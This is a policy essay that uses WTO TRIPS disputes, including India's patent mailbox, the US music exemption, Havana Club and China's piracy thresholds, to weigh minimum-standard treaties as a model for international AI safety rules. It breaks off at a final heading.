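# Minimum-standard trade treaties as a model for AI safety rules

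## How a minimum-standard trade treaty works

A minimum-standard treaty requires every party to bring its law up to a stated level of protection. Parties may provide more protection, and each chooses its own legal means. The best-known example is TRIPS, the agreement on patents, copyright, trademarks and related rights that binds all 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements. Governments signed it in 1994, and the text now in force is the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017).

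Some people who work on AI policy see TRIPS as a model. Countries differ in how they regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and a single worldwide rulebook looks hard to agree on. Under a treaty like TRIPS, each country would keep its own agencies, courts and statutes, provided that its AI developers faced at least a certain set of safety duties. It is unclear whether such a treaty would keep national rules strict enough to be useful, since the freedom that makes it easy to sign may also make it easy to weaken in practice. Trade law offers some thirty years of evidence on this, because governments have repeatedly tested how little they can do under a minimum standard.

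### The 1994 bargain

The WTO grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that dealt mainly with border taxes on goods. In September 1986 GATT's members opened the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO. The United States and Japan wanted intellectual property on the agenda, but most developing countries did not. A. V. Ganesan, India's chief negotiator for most of the years from 1989 to 1993, gives their reasons in Watal and Taubman's *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (2015), a collection of negotiators' recollections. Industrialised countries owned nearly 99 per cent of the world's patents and other intellectual property, and stronger patents threatened the supply of cheap medicines to the poor.

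The treaties then in force required little of these countries. The Paris Convention of 1883 covered patents and trademarks, and the Berne Convention of 1886 covered copyright. But the Paris Convention set no patent term and let countries refuse patents on whole classes of invention. According to the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), more than fifty countries granted no patents on medicines when the talks began, and in one country a patent lasted a single year. The South Centre is a policy institute of developing-country governments. Its director, Carlos Correa, wrote the history and had led the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators during the talks.

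Governments could also do little about a breach. They could take another government to the International Court of Justice, but Jörg Reinbothe, who negotiated for the European Communities, recalls in Watal and Taubman that nobody had ever done so. India still stayed out of the Paris Convention because, Ganesan explains, even these loose obligations would have limited its freedom to write its own patent law. This suggests that governments see a treaty obligation as a constraint even when it isn't enforced.

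India gave up its opposition in April 1989, and Ganesan lists American pressure first among the reasons. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government impose trade penalties when it decides for itself that a foreign country's practices are unfair. A 1988 law added a companion procedure, Special 301. The US government put India on its priority watch list in 1989 and in a worse category from 1991 to 1994, mainly over medicine patents. Indian garment makers were among the exporters at risk.

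In exchange for accepting TRIPS, developing countries wanted better access to foreign markets for their food and textiles. Correa writes that developed countries made clear they would grant no concessions in those sectors without an agreement on intellectual property. The results of the round came as one package, so a country could not reject TRIPS and keep the rest.

Correa thinks coercion explains the outcome better than negotiation between equals. Ganesan concedes that US pressure was the main reason India changed its position, but he thinks India also gained something. India was opening its economy by then and wanted a rule that would send every trade dispute to the WTO, to protect it from unilateral US action under Section 301. It largely got that rule, since a member can now declare another in breach of a WTO agreement only through the WTO's own procedures. India had opposed the minimum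 standards but accepted them partly to get this protection.

The industries that had lobbied for TRIPS liked the WTO because it linked patent rules to trade. According to Abbott (2025), in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World*, a developing country would hesitate to break a promise on patents if its farm and commodity exporters might suffer for it. The Paris and Berne Conventions had no such link, and a free-standing AI treaty would lack one too unless its drafters attached something that reluctant governments badly wanted.

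### The three sentences of Article 1.1

The first paragraph of Article 1 of TRIPS sets out the treaty's design. It requires members to "give effect to the provisions of this Agreement." Members may protect intellectual property more strongly than the agreement requires, but they do not have to, and any extra protection must not contravene the agreement. They are also "free to determine the appropriate method of implementing the provisions" within their own legal system and practice.

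On a plain reading, the last sentence lets governments choose the method but still requires them to achieve the result. The two are harder to separate in a real dispute, since a government accused of falling short will usually answer that it has only chosen a different method. The central question in a later case about Chinese patent injunctions was how much the opening sentence requires by itself.

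UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, describes TRIPS as the first WTO agreement to require fairly detailed rules inside national legal systems, along with procedures to enforce them. A tariff agreement requires a country to limit what it charges, and anyone at a customs post can see whether it does. To comply with TRIPS, a government must pass laws, give its courts powers to order injunctions and damages, and set up offices to run the system. UNCTAD says this heavier burden is why TRIPS has transition periods, while GATT mostly has none. AI safety rules would carry the same burden, because governments would also have to create laws and institutions to comply.

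### Floor, ceiling and harmonisation

Article 33 of TRIPS requires patents to last at least twenty years from the date of filing, so a country may grant twenty-five years but not fifteen.

A ceiling limits how strict a party's rules may be. TRIPS has a small one in Article 9.2, under which copyright covers the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. A country therefore may not give a novelist exclusive rights over a bare plot idea. Ceilings are more familiar in trade law than minimum standards, since a strict product rule can keep imports out as well as a tariff can. Even the TRIPS chapter on enforcement requires that procedures not create barriers to legitimate trade.

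Full harmonisation would make the minimum standard the maximum as well. If Article 33 had set the patent term at exactly twenty years, every country would have the same term and none could experiment with a longer one.

### Where national leeway comes from

National leeway is the freedom that a treaty leaves each party in how it meets the standard. In TRIPS it comes from several places, and some of them have caused far more trouble than others:

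- Open terms. Article 61 requires criminal penalties for wilful trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy "on a commercial scale", and nowhere does the agreement define that scale. Article 27 requires patents for inventions that involve an "inventive step", another phrase that each country's patent office has to fill in.
- Exceptions. A country may limit copyright in "certain special cases" that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. It may also grant a compulsory licence, which is permission to use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Article 31 attaches conditions, among them adequate payment to the owner, but Ganesan was content with it because it does not restrict the grounds on which a government may act.
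- Choice of method. Some articles spell the choice out. A country may protect textile designs through design law or through copyright, and plant varieties through patents, through a special system of its own, or through a mixture.
- Transition periods. Every member had one year from January 1995. Developing countries had until 2000, and until 2005 for product patents in fields where they had granted none before. They could not use the delay to move further from the standard. The least-developed countries had until 2006, with a right to ask for more, and the South Centre (2025) notes that their extended periods still apply thirty years on.
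- Security. Article 73 frees a member from its obligations where it invokes essential security interests, in wording that a case about piracy in Saudi Arabia later put to the test.

Article 41.5 of TRIPS also gives members leeway, because it does not oblige them to divide resources in any particular way between enforcing intellectual property and enforcing the law in general. A member must have the required courts, powers and penalties, but it can decide how many police officers or inspectors to assign to the work. For AI safety, this leeway could matter more than any exception, since a testing law achieves little if the regulator has nobody able to interpret the test results.

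A member may not enter a reservation to any article of TRIPS without the consent of the other members, so it cannot simply sign the treaty and leave out the parts it dislikes.

### How a dispute runs

Only governments can bring a WTO case, so a company that thinks a foreign law falls below the treaty's minimum standard has to persuade its own government to act. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure, with a time limit for nearly every step.

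| Stage | What happens | Time limit on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The complaining government asks for confidential talks | 60 days before it may request a panel, or 20 in urgent cases |
| Panel | Three experts, normally from countries outside the dispute, hear the case and write a report | As a rule six months, and at most nine from the panel's creation to publication |
| Appeal | Three members of a standing body of seven review points of law only | 60 days, at most 90 |
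| Time to comply | The losing government changes its law or practice | A "reasonable period", with 15 months as the guideline maximum |
| Retaliation | The complainant withdraws trade benefits if the breach continues | Available after 20 days of failed talks on compensation; arbitrators have 60 days to settle any quarrel over the amount |

A government accused of a breach cannot veto the creation of a panel, the adoption of its report or the request to retaliate. WTO members approve each step collectively, but approval is automatic unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees to refuse it. Appeals are now the weak point, because the WTO no longer has a working appeals court and a government can leave a ruling unresolved by appealing it.

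The time limits add up to about two and a half years from the first request for talks to the first retaliation, if the losing side resists throughout and every deadline is met. That total excludes disputes over whether a new law fixes the breach, which go back to a panel for another 90 days.

The parties are mostly responsible for gathering evidence. A panel may ask any person or body for information and may consult outside experts. Members "should" respond promptly and fully, but the rules set no penalty for a government that declines. TRIPS also lets a member withhold confidential information if disclosing it would hurt law enforcement or a firm's legitimate commercial interests, and any information whose disclosure the member considers contrary to its essential security interests. These limits might decide a case about what inspectors or developers did in practice, though they matter little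 in a case about the text of a statute.

### What a losing government owes

A panel that finds a breach recommends that the government bring its law into line with the agreement. It does not award damages. In the rules, "compensation" means a voluntary offer to the complainant, typically better market access, for the period until the breach ends.

If the losing side neither complies nor makes an acceptable offer, the complainant may ask to retaliate. It should look first to the sector where the breach occurred, then to other sectors under the same agreement, and in serious cases to a different agreement. A patent dispute can therefore lead to tariffs on fruit. The amount must be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", which in practice means the trade or licence income the complainant is losing because of the breach.

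Suppose a country keeps its patent law below the treaty's minimum standard for eight years, costing another country's firms $50 million a year. The second country brings a case and wins. If the first country then amends its law within the reasonable period allowed, it owes nothing for the eight years or for the months it took to comply. If it refuses, the second country may withdraw trade benefits worth about $50 million a year from then on, but must stop as soon as the law changes. Formally, the first country must still comply, and the rules do not accept retaliation as a substitute, but a finance ministry might reasonably see the lost benefits as the price of keeping the law.

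A complainant can win a WTO case without proving that it lost trade, because the rules presume that a breach does harm. But the size of the penalty depends on the loss, which could conceivably be estimated for pirated films or copied drugs. A country that let its AI developers skip safety tests might endanger its neighbours without costing their exporters anything, so a penalty calculated the WTO's way could come to almost nothing.

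How much the penalties ever mattered is disputed. Abbott doubts that a small group of trade experts sitting as judges could control the key economic interests of the United States, the European Union or China, and he describes the WTO of late 2025 as largely an afterthought in trade negotiations. Yet he judges that members put the TRIPS standards into their national laws "well enough", and he expects the standards to outlast the WTO because governments do not rewrite patent codes lightly. If he is right, minimum standards can last for reasons that have little to do with retaliation. His argument is more convincing about whether countries adopt and keep these laws than about whether they apply them.

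### An AI safety floor, and five questions

A similar treaty for AI would require every party to impose minimum duties, such as testing, incident reporting and security, on developers of the most capable AI systems. These duties would form an AI safety floor. One country might impose them through a licensing office and another through its courts.

National rules could differ without the treaty failing. If the treaty gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident, a country that required a report within three would have a stricter rule, which the treaty would allow. The worry is fragmentation, where national rules diverge so far that some fall below the minimum or conflict with one another. A country would fall below the minimum if it defined "serious incident" so narrowly that nothing ever qualified. Two countries' rules would conflict if one required a developer to hand over its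 security test results and the other made it a crime to send them abroad.

Anyone can check a patent term of twenty years from filing by reading the statute. "Adequate testing" is much more like "commercial scale", a term that is open to interpretation. Drafters can add a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, above which a rule applies. The threshold determines which developers the duty covers, but not whether they have tested properly.

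Disputes over patents, food or factory wages differ in almost every detail, so comparing them takes a fixed set of questions:

1. Did the law change? This is the easiest to answer, since TRIPS members must publish their laws and notify them to the WTO. They sent in 116 notifications of laws and regulations in 2024 alone, by the count that Abbott cites.
2. Did practice change? A government can amend a statute to satisfy a panel and leave its police, patent examiners or inspectors working as before.
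3. Could the complainant prove the breach? A rule may be too weak in fact while the evidence stays in the hands of the government that wrote it.
4. How long did correction take, counting from the first formal complaint? A delay that is tolerable for copyright royalties may not be for an AI system already in use.
5. What did the breach cost the country that committed it, in money, lost trade or anything else that its government would notice?

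## India's patent law and the US music exemption: two states that lost

India lost a TRIPS dispute in 1997 and the United States lost one in 2000, both among the first to reach a panel. India amended its patent law within the agreed time, while the United States paid $3.3 million and left its copyright law unchanged. These outcomes partly support the view that minimum standards bind weak countries while strong ones can pay to keep their laws, but the two cases also differed in how much money was at stake and in who stood to lose from a change in the law.

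### India's mailbox

When TRIPS took effect in January 1995, Indian law allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. India had until 2005 to change this. The delay could have left a decade of inventions without patents, because only new inventions can be patented, and a drug invented in 1996 would no longer count as new after years of publication and sale. Article 70.8 of TRIPS therefore required any country using the delay to accept applications for drug and farm-chemical patents from the start of 1995, an arrangement lawyers call the mailbox. India could wait until 2005 to examine the applications, but it then had to judge each invention as of its filing date and grant those that qualified a patent for the rest of the twenty-year term.

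In the meantime, Article 70.9 let a company with an application in the mailbox claim exclusive marketing rights for up to five years once India approved its drug for sale. Another WTO member had to have already patented and approved the same drug. The United States called these rights the quid pro quo for the long delay.

India first set up its mailbox by ordinance, a decree that the president may issue when Parliament is not sitting. The ordinance lapsed in March 1995. A bill to replace it passed the lower house and went to a committee of the upper house, but lapsed when Parliament was dissolved in May 1996. From April 1995 the government relied on what it called administrative instructions. Under these, patent offices were to store drug applications and send none to an examiner before 2005.

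This appeared to work. By October 1997 the offices had received 1,924 applications, 531 of them from American applicants, and had rejected none. India argued that the article required only "a means" of filing, which it had provided, and that Article 1.1 let it choose the means.

### Why the instructions failed

The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeals court, explained the problem in *India – Patent Protection for Pharmaceutical and Agricultural Chemical Products* (1997). India's Patents Act still made medicines unpatentable. It also required the head of the patent office to send every complete application to an examiner and refuse any that covered an unpatentable substance. The instructions required officials to ignore these duties. A rival drug maker could have asked an Indian court to enforce the Act, and foreign applicants might then have lost their filing dates.

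India did little to help its own case. It never gave the panel or the appeals judges the text of the instructions. It had not used its power under the Patents Act to issue formal rules, which would have gone before Parliament. An expert group had already advised the government that the mailbox needed a formal legal basis.

The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that India was in breach, but rejected two of the panel's ideas because neither appears in the treaty. The panel had wanted a mailbox secure enough to remove "any reasonable doubts" about the patents that might result from it. It had also read TRIPS in light of members' legitimate expectations about conditions of competition. The Appellate Body found that India owed applicants only a sound legal basis for preserving the novelty of their inventions and their filing dates.

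The judges were less generous about who decides whether a national law is good enough. India thought the panel should have given it the benefit of the doubt on the meaning of Indian law. The judges replied that this would mean only India could assess whether Indian law complied, which "clearly, cannot be so." A government may choose its method, but a panel will ask whether that method would survive a challenge in the country's own courts. A party to an AI treaty might rely on a ministerial memo telling its regulator to collect safety test results, under a statute that gave the regulator no such power. On this reasoning, the party would be in breach even if every developer had cooperated so far.

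The United States could prove its case easily because it could build it from a published statute. The claim about exclusive marketing rights was even easier to prove, since India had no law on them. India argued that it didn't need one until somebody qualified for the rights. The Appellate Body disagreed. According to the United States, at least one American company had already met the conditions but could not find out how to apply.

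### What India changed, and what it kept

WTO members adopted the rulings in January 1998, and the two governments agreed on fifteen months for India to comply. The European Communities, as the EU was then called at the WTO, had filed a separate complaint over the same gaps (WTO 1998), which India also lost. In March 1999 India's Parliament passed an amendment that created a statutory mailbox and a procedure for exclusive marketing rights. It backdated the amendment to January 1995 to give applications already filed a legal basis.

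A further amendment in 2005 introduced patents on medicines themselves, on the date TRIPS required, but also limited those patents. Indian firms that had invested heavily in a mailbox drug and were selling it before 2005 could continue if they paid the new patent holder a reasonable royalty. Section 3(d) of the Patents Act now barred patents on new forms of a known substance unless they improved its known efficacy. Salts, crystal forms and similar variants count as the same substance unless they differ significantly in efficacy. Section 3(d) was meant to stop companies from extending a monopoly by patenting small changes to an old drug.

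The Swiss company Novartis tested section 3(d) with Glivec, a leukaemia drug. It filed a mailbox application in 1998 for one crystal form of the active ingredient and obtained exclusive marketing rights in 2003, using both procedures that India created after losing at the WTO. The patent office rejected the application in 2006, and the Supreme Court dismissed the company's final appeal in April 2013. Novartis had evidence that the body absorbed about 30 per cent more of the drug in its new form. The court held that a medicine's efficacy means therapeutic efficacy, and that better absorption did not by itself show that patients would do better.

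It is unclear whether section 3(d) complies with TRIPS. Article 27 requires patents for inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use, and it prohibits discrimination between fields of technology. Critics say India has added a fourth test that applies almost entirely to chemistry and medicine. India's Supreme Court gave this argument some support when it described the section as a second tier of standards for those products. India's defence is that TRIPS does not define "invention" or "inventive step", so a country may decide that a modified salt of a known drug is not new or inventive enough to qualify. That defence would have a fair chance, because the Appellate Body refused in 1997 to read unwritten duties into the agreement.

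No WTO panel has decided whether section 3(d) complies with TRIPS, because no government has brought a case against it since it took its present form in 2005. Novartis raised the issue in the Madras High Court, which declined in 2007 to rule on it because the WTO has its own procedure for such questions. The United States has only complained about the section in its Special 301 reviews. Potential complainants were probably deterred by the embarrassment of a case about the price of cancer drugs and by the risk of losing it, since a loss would have shown every other country that it could copy the Indian text. India did what the WTO ruling against it required, then used the treaty's undefined terms to recover part of what it had originally wanted.

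### Music in American bars

A bar that plays songs to its customers normally needs a licence from the songwriters, which it buys from a collecting society. Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act excuses some businesses from paying when the music comes from a radio or television broadcast. As USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act* recounts (USTR is the office of the US Trade Representative, which runs American trade disputes), the exemption took its current shape in the Fairness in Music Licensing Act of 1998. There are two parts to it:

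- The homestyle exemption covers a business that uses a single receiver of the kind people have at home. After 1998 it applied to very little music, chiefly broadcasts of operas and other dramatic works.
- The business exemption covers ordinary songs. Bars and restaurants under 3,750 square feet and shops under 2,000 square feet pay nothing, whatever equipment they use. Larger premises also pay nothing if they keep within limits on the number of loudspeakers and screens.

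The European Communities complained in January 1999. The United States relied on Article 13 of TRIPS, which allows exceptions to copyright if they pass every part of the three-step test. The WTO panel report *United States – Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act* (2000) explains what each step requires.

1. The "certain special cases" that Article 13 allows must be clearly defined and also narrow in their reach.
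2. A free use conflicts with normal exploitation of the work if it competes with the ways in which owners ordinarily earn money from it.
3. Some loss to the owner is acceptable, but an unreasonable loss of income is not, and the panel counted potential as well as actual losses.

The business exemption was defined precisely enough, but it covered between 45 and 73 per cent of the businesses concerned, depending on whether one counted shops, restaurants or bars. The panel did not think an exception covering most of a market could be a special case, and it found that the exemption also failed the other two steps. The homestyle exemption, which covered 13 to 18 per cent of businesses and hardly any music, passed all three. The United States did not appeal.

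The ruling is a useful precedent for treaties with open wording. Article 13 doesn't limit how many businesses an exception may cover, but the panel gave "special" a meaning by counting those that benefited. The American law's two thresholds, 3,750 and 2,000 square feet, helped the complainant by making that count possible. An AI treaty with an exception for "limited" research use could be enforced in a similar way if someone had figures on how many developers relied on it.

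### What the breach was worth

The two sides then agreed to let arbitrators value the European losses. According to Grossman and Mavroidis (2003), in *Would've or Should've?*, the European Communities asked for all the royalties that small bars and restaurants would have owed if every one had held a licence. The arbitrators instead estimated what songwriters would actually have collected, which was far less because the American collecting societies had never managed to license every bar. In the WTO's *United States – Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act* (2001), the arbitrators put the loss at €1,219,900 a year.

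Their method has the awkward consequence that a country with a long record of lax enforcement would owe less than one that had been strict and then relaxed its law, because the worse a right was enforced before the breach, the less the breach costs.

Congress did not amend the statute by the compliance deadline at the end of 2001. In January 2002 the European Communities asked for permission to retaliate by charging American copyright owners a fee at the European border. The two sides soon put that request on hold and in June 2003 reported a temporary settlement. The United States paid $3.3 million into a fund for European songwriters' societies to cover the three years to December 2004. That is $1.1 million a year, close to the arbitrators' figure at 2001 exchange rates. The money came from American taxpayers, so the bars and shops had no reason to want the law changed.

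The two governments have announced no payment for any later period. At the arbitrators' rate, and ignoring inflation, the unpaid losses from then until mid-2026 come to about €26 million.

The business exemption is still in force, and the United States has to report on its progress at meetings of the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), where all WTO members oversee rulings. IP-Watch's *US Again Target Of Complaints Of Persistent Non-Compliance At WTO DSB* (2015) records American officials telling the February 2015 meeting that they would continue to confer with the EU and with Congress "in order to reach a mutually satisfactory resolution of this matter". USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) repeats those words. EU diplomats said in 2015 that they would like to resolve the case "as soon as possible", and they said so again in July 2026, according to *EU Statements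 as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. By then the American status report had reached its 247th addendum.

### The Havana Club trademark

A dispute over the Havana Club rum trademark lasted almost as long. Cuba's revolutionary government seized the distillery that made the rum, and the Cuban state company Cubaexport registered the name in the United States in 1976. Cuba later began selling the rum abroad with the French company Pernod Ricard. Bacardi bought the former owners' claim and sells its own Havana Club in the United States. In 1998 Congress passed Section 211, which stopped American courts from recognising Cuban claims to the trademarks of confiscated businesses unless the original owner consented.

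This case was much weaker than the one about music. USTR's *Section 211 Omnibus Appropriations Act of 1998* notes that the panel rejected 13 of the EU's 14 claims, and that the Appellate Body reversed its finding on the other in 2002. The appeals judges confirmed that each country may decide who owns a trademark. But they found that the United States had broken the rules on equal treatment, though not the minimum standard of protection, because Section 211 could treat Cuban claimants worse than Americans or other foreigners in the same position.

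In June 2005 the EU agreed not to seek retaliation for the time being, and the United States agreed not to object later that the EU had waited too long. Congress then considered rival bills for years. The United States (2014) told the DSB that some would repeal Section 211 and others would modify it. *Cuba Large Friends Trying To Corner US Into Compliance* (IP-Watch, 2015) reports that the American delegation presented its 147th status report in March 2015. Cuba was making most of the complaints, but the delegation insisted that its dispute was with the EU. In early 2016 the US government gave Cubaexport a licence to renew its registration. *US move on Havana Club doesn't resolve dispute, say EU and Cuba* (Raja, 2016) reports their response that one licence did not fix the law.

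Congress finally amended the law in *Public Law 118–137*, which President Biden signed on 1 December 2024. The amendment deleted the words that had singled out Cuban claimants but kept the bar. The bar now applies to a claimant of any nationality who knew, or had reason to know, that the mark came from a confiscated business, and it binds government agencies as well as courts. On its face, this removes much of the discrimination, although the law still covers only property that Cuba confiscated. Pernod Ricard, on whose behalf the EU had in effect brought the case, is worse off than before.

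No panel has ruled on whether the amendment ends the breach. USTR still lists the dispute as pending, but its April 2026 statements to the DSB covered four other rulings against the United States and omitted this one, which suggests that the US government considers the matter closed. Litigation over the trademark continues in American courts. The Spirits Business (2026) reported in June that an appeals court had upheld Cuba's previous renewal. The next renewal was due on 27 June 2026, and Bacardi says the trademark office is no longer allowed to grant it.

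### Do minimum standards bind only the weak?

| | India: mailbox | United States: music | United States: Havana Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal complaint | July 1996 | January 1999 | July 1999 |
| WTO members adopt the ruling | January 1998 | July 2000 | February 2002 |
| Law amended | March 1999 | No | December 2024, effect disputed or untested |
| Time from complaint to amendment | Under 3 years | Over 27 years and still open | Over 25 years |
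| Payment or retaliation | None | $3.3 million for three years | None |

These dates fit the suspicion that power decides the outcome. India had faced American trade threats over medicine patents since 1989 and had reason to fear retaliation, whereas the EU never carried out its threat against the United States. *United States Chided As TRIPS Scofflaw At WTO* (IP-Watch, 2013) quotes Cuba's ambassador, who found it "very ironic" that Washington promoted intellectual property laws while keeping Section 211. Cuba could have brought a case itself, but the American embargo left it with almost no trade to withdraw in retaliation.

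Even so, "priced" is too generous a word for the music arrangement. The United States paid for three years, and since then the breach has had no measurable consequences for it beyond some tedious meetings.

The main objection to explaining the two outcomes by power is that the US case involved so little money. Full retaliation, at €1.2 million a year, would have been barely noticeable to either economy, and the EU had little reason to start a quarrel over it. The Indian case, by contrast, concerned future patents on medicines in a country of about a billion people. A powerful government that ignores a cheap ruling might still comply with an expensive one. Settling the question would take a dispute in which the United States stood to lose billions, or one in which a small country got away with a breach as cheap as the music exemption.

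Domestic politics also explains some of the difference. In both countries the executive said it wanted to comply and the legislature was the obstacle. But the Indian government had been trying to pass a mailbox law since 1994, before any complaint, and the ruling gave it a better argument for a bill it already wanted. At that stage it needed Parliament to approve only a filing system and some temporary marketing rights, and the more painful reform was six years away. Congress would have had to take money from thousands of bars and restaurants. Their owners had won the exemption in 1998 as part of a bargain that also gave copyright holders twenty more years of protection, and few members of Congress would have wanted to reopen it for European songwriters. The Havana Club dispute had well-funded companies on both sides. *Biden blocks Cuban trademarks boosting Bacardi's Havana Club claim* (The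 Drinks Business, 2024) reports that Bacardi and Pernod Ricard both lobbied Congress on the bill that became law.

TRIPS complaints are not aimed mainly at weak members. Wolters Kluwer's *TRIPS in Dispute* counts 45 complaints in thirty years, of which the United States filed 18 and the EU 11. The most frequent targets were the EU itself, with seven, and China, with six. American officials also say the United States resolves more than 90 per cent of the disputes it loses, but the cases discussed here are not enough to judge overall compliance rates.

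Two defeats are not enough to separate the effect of power from the effect of small stakes, and small stakes may matter more for AI. The music exemption survived because the victim's provable loss was small and the penalty could not exceed that loss. Any country, weak or strong, would have the same protection if its breach caused little provable loss, and skipping AI safety tests might well be such a breach.

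## China's piracy thresholds: proving that a national rule is too weak

In April 2007 the United States brought a case against China over its criminal laws on piracy and counterfeiting. China had such laws, as TRIPS requires, but its prosecutors could act only above certain thresholds. The United States argued that these were so high that commercial pirates escaped. The text of the statute settled much less than it had in the mailbox case, which India lost largely on the wording of its own law. To win, the United States had to show what commercial activity looked like in Chinese markets, but it failed to, whereas the panel in the music case had figures for how many businesses the American exemption covered.

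### The numbers in Chinese law

Article 61 of TRIPS requires every member to provide criminal penalties for wilful counterfeiting and piracy "on a commercial scale". No earlier intellectual property treaty with a wide membership had set a minimum standard for criminal enforcement. China's Criminal Law punished these acts only if the circumstances were "serious" or the sums "relatively large". In 2004 and 2007, China's highest court and its top prosecution office defined those phrases with numerical thresholds, which the WTO's *China – Measures Affecting the Protection and Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (2009) sets out.

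| Offence | Lowest amounts that allowed prosecution |
|---|---|
| Using a counterfeit trademark | ¥50,000 of goods, or ¥30,000 of profit |
| Using two or more counterfeit trademarks | ¥30,000 of goods, or ¥20,000 of profit |
| Selling goods with a counterfeit trademark | ¥50,000 of sales |
| Copying or distributing copyright works for profit | 500 copies, ¥50,000 of goods, or ¥30,000 of profit |
| Selling pirated copies | ¥100,000 of profit |

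¥50,000 was worth about $6,250 at the time. An offender had to reach only one of the figures listed for an offence. China lowered the copy threshold from 1,000 to 500 in April 2007, the month of the American complaint.

Courts could add together goods from different premises and, in some cases, from up to five years of offending. But they normally valued fakes at the price of the fake rather than the genuine product. Suppose a workshop copied a ¥5,000 watch and sold the copies for ¥50 each at a small profit. It would reach the ¥50,000 threshold after a thousand watches, but would need only ten if they were valued at the genuine price. Officials could still fine pirates who stayed below the thresholds, though neither government argued that administrative fines were enough to satisfy Article 61.

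### What "commercial scale" means

China first argued that Article 61 was too vague to create a specific obligation, and that Article 1.1 in any case let each country choose how to implement the treaty. It also asked for extra deference, arguing that criminal law is close to the core of sovereignty.

The panel rejected these arguments. Governments could have written more leeway over criminal law into the treaty if they had wanted it, and they did write in some: Article 61 already excludes patents, accidental copying and anything below a commercial scale. The freedom to choose a method under Article 1.1 "does not grant Members freedom to implement a lower standard", so a government cannot defend a rule that is too weak by calling it a national method.

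The panel was more cautious about Article 41.5, the clause that leaves enforcement budgets to each country. It ruled only on which acts China had to criminalize, not on whether China had to prosecute anyone.

The two sides also disagreed about what "commercial scale" meant. The United States initially said it covered anyone who infringed for financial return. China said it meant a significant magnitude of infringement, and drew on examples from industry. The panel accepted neither view. In 1988 the United States had proposed a rule for infringement that was "wilful and commercial", but the negotiators chose other words, so "scale" had to refer to size. The panel defined commercial scale as "the magnitude or extent of typical or usual commercial activity" for a given product in a given market. By that definition, a few dozen copies might be enough for specialised engineering software, while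 thousands might be needed for cheap DVDs.

When the panel asked whether China had to abolish its numerical thresholds, the United States replied, in USTR's *Responses by the United States of America* (2008), that Chinese law had to cover all commercial-scale piracy. It did not object to numerical thresholds in themselves. The panel therefore refused to assume that a fixed number was a breach, even though one number for all products is poorly suited to a standard that changes with the product. China would comply if its thresholds in fact covered every case of commercial-scale piracy, and the United States had to prove that they did not.

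### The evidence that failed

The example the United States used most often was a pirate with 499 copies, one short of the limit. The panel thought this showed where Chinese law drew its line but gave no information about normal commerce in China. The United States also relied on other material:

- Press articles described a wholesale mall with 30,000 stores, six floors of small shops in another mall, and the trade in fake pens. The panel gave the articles no weight on prices and markets, because they were mostly anecdotal and nothing corroborated them. It called the evidence on how fragmented Chinese retailing was "too little and too random".
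- A coalition of copyright industries had recorded how many discs officials seized in each raid, sometimes as few as five. These figures measured the stock on the shelves that day, which might be a small part of what a shop sold. The United States also claimed that pirates kept their stock just below the threshold. But the share of raids that found fewer than 500 copies was similar before and after 500 became the limit.
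- Canada, which took part as a third party, had supplied China's national income per person. The panel considered this far too general to show the usual size of a business.
- Nintendo's records showed seizures of components and packaging, which the United States said Chinese courts ignored because they counted only finished goods. China produced the judgment in one of Nintendo's own cases, and the court had counted semi-finished products.

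China's economic census showed that ¥50,000 was less than 1 per cent of the average retail business's annual revenue, but 29 per cent of the average for the smallest household retailers. The panel found these averages too broad as well, because they were not broken down by product.

The United States had asked China for information under a TRIPS article that lets members request it. China declined and pointed to official websites, newspapers and magazines. When the United States then relied on newspapers, China objected that they were anecdotal. Saggi and Trachtman (2011), in *Incomplete Harmonization Contracts in International Economic Law*, see this as a general problem, since officials who enforce a law properly leave little evidence of failure and those who don't have no reason to incriminate themselves.

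That explains only part of the American defeat. The missing facts were about ordinary trade, such as how many discs a typical shop sells, and a market research firm could have gathered them without help from the Chinese police. The panel saw no sign that such evidence was hard to get. The United States had filed a report on China's film market and a letter from Nintendo with product prices, but it did not cite either for this purpose, and the panel would not search the exhibits to make the American case. *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report On China IP Protection* (Mara, 2009) quotes the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, who called the lack of evidence "pretty stunning".

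### The claims that succeeded

The United States did better with two claims that it could prove from Chinese legal texts. Article 4 of China's Copyright Law denied protection to works whose publication the law prohibited. China argued that copyright in a banned book was worthless because nobody could sell it. The panel replied that a government's right to censor a work does not allow it to cancel the author's copyright. The panel found a breach for works that had failed content review and for passages that censors had cut, but the United States did not prove that works still awaiting review lacked protection.

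This claim was based on the Berne Convention, which TRIPS incorporates. The United States took it to the WTO, but Wolters Kluwer points out that it could have gone to the International Court of Justice instead, because neither country had opted out of that court's jurisdiction.

The other successful claim was about counterfeit goods seized by customs. Under Chinese rules, destroying the goods was the last resort, after donating them to charity, selling them to the trademark owner or auctioning them with the false marks removed. The panel objected only to the auctions, because under TRIPS, removing the mark is enough to let counterfeit goods back on the market only in exceptional cases. The ruling made little practical difference, because Chinese customs had not auctioned any infringing imports between 2005 and 2007, and 99.85 per cent of the infringing goods it disposed of in that period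 were exports, which the TRIPS rule does not cover.

China amended its Copyright Law on 26 February 2010 and its customs rules on 17 March, three days before the deadline (Mara, 2010, *China Tells WTO*). These changes took just under three years from the complaint, about as long as in the Indian case. The United States asked for copies of the new texts and did not immediately agree that China had complied. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Protection and Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* still lists the dispute as pending. The ruling did not require China to change its criminal thresholds, and the copyright amendment may have been worth little to authors whose books remained banned.

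### Respect for national law, or an unenforceable standard?

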